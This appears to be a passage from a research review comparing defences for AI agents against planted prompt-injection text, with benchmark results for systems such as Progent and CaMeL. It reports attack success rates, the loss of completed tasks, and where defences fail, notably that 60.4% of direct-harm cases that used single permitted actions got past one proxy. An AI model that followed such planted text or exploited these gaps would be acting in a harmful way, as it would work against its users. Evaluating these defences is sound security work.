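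Dividing the work among agents also reduces a problem called label creep. Once an agent has read something sensitive, a cautious system treats everything it produces afterwards as sensitive and may block harmless actions. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model, mostly on tasks of 20 tool calls. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents lowered the share of calls that carried a sensitive label but did not eliminate label creep. Using more agents also helped, but it added connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

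### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers often test these policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and encounters planted text meant to redirect it. The results below come from AgentDojo and similar benchmarks.

| Policy | Successful attacks, without and with the policy | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, with GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
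| Muruaga's system, attacks that send data out | 75–100% and 0% | 8.6 or 13.9 points lower |
| CaMeL on each of several agents, average of five models | 12.9% and 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, on a different benchmark |
| *APPA*, three models | 30.0–39.5% and 0% | Falls from 90.0–92.5% to 64.2–76.7% |

Muruaga's system had the smaller loss when a simulated person approved actions above the threshold and the larger loss when the system refused them all, so approval recovered about five points. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a language model wrote the rules for each task and proposed changes as the agent worked. Only 6% of these changes gave the agent more permissions and so needed approval. The attack success rate fell to 0% when a person reviewed the initial rules and these changes, compared with 1.0% when the system accepted them automatically.

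The figures for CaMeL provide little evidence about request 8, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any policies on where data may go. They measured only whether planted text could change the agents' plans. According to Garby and colleagues, turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes on AgentDojo. Stronger models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions. Without those policies, CaMeL lowered the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by an average of 13.4 points.

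Most of these researchers tested their own systems, and the results depend on the benchmark. Progent appears to reduce task completion more in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing system. In that paper's tests, Progent completed 93.7% of the tasks on one benchmark but 69.2% on another. In the same comparison, CaMeL completed 31.0% of tasks and blocked 99.3% of attacks.

Benchmarks need paired controls as well. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test even without CaMeL, so its result can't show whether CaMeL works. Muruaga avoided this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. This is the better test for a proxy because the proxy's rules have to hold when the model fails.

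Even so, 60.4% of InjecAgent's 510 direct-harm cases got past Muruaga's system. Each used a single action the agent was allowed to take, so the system had no forbidden combination to detect. Muruaga leaves these cases to checks on the details of each call. A list of verified accounts can catch a payment to a stranger, as ScopeGate's did, but nobody can list every acceptable comment in advance.
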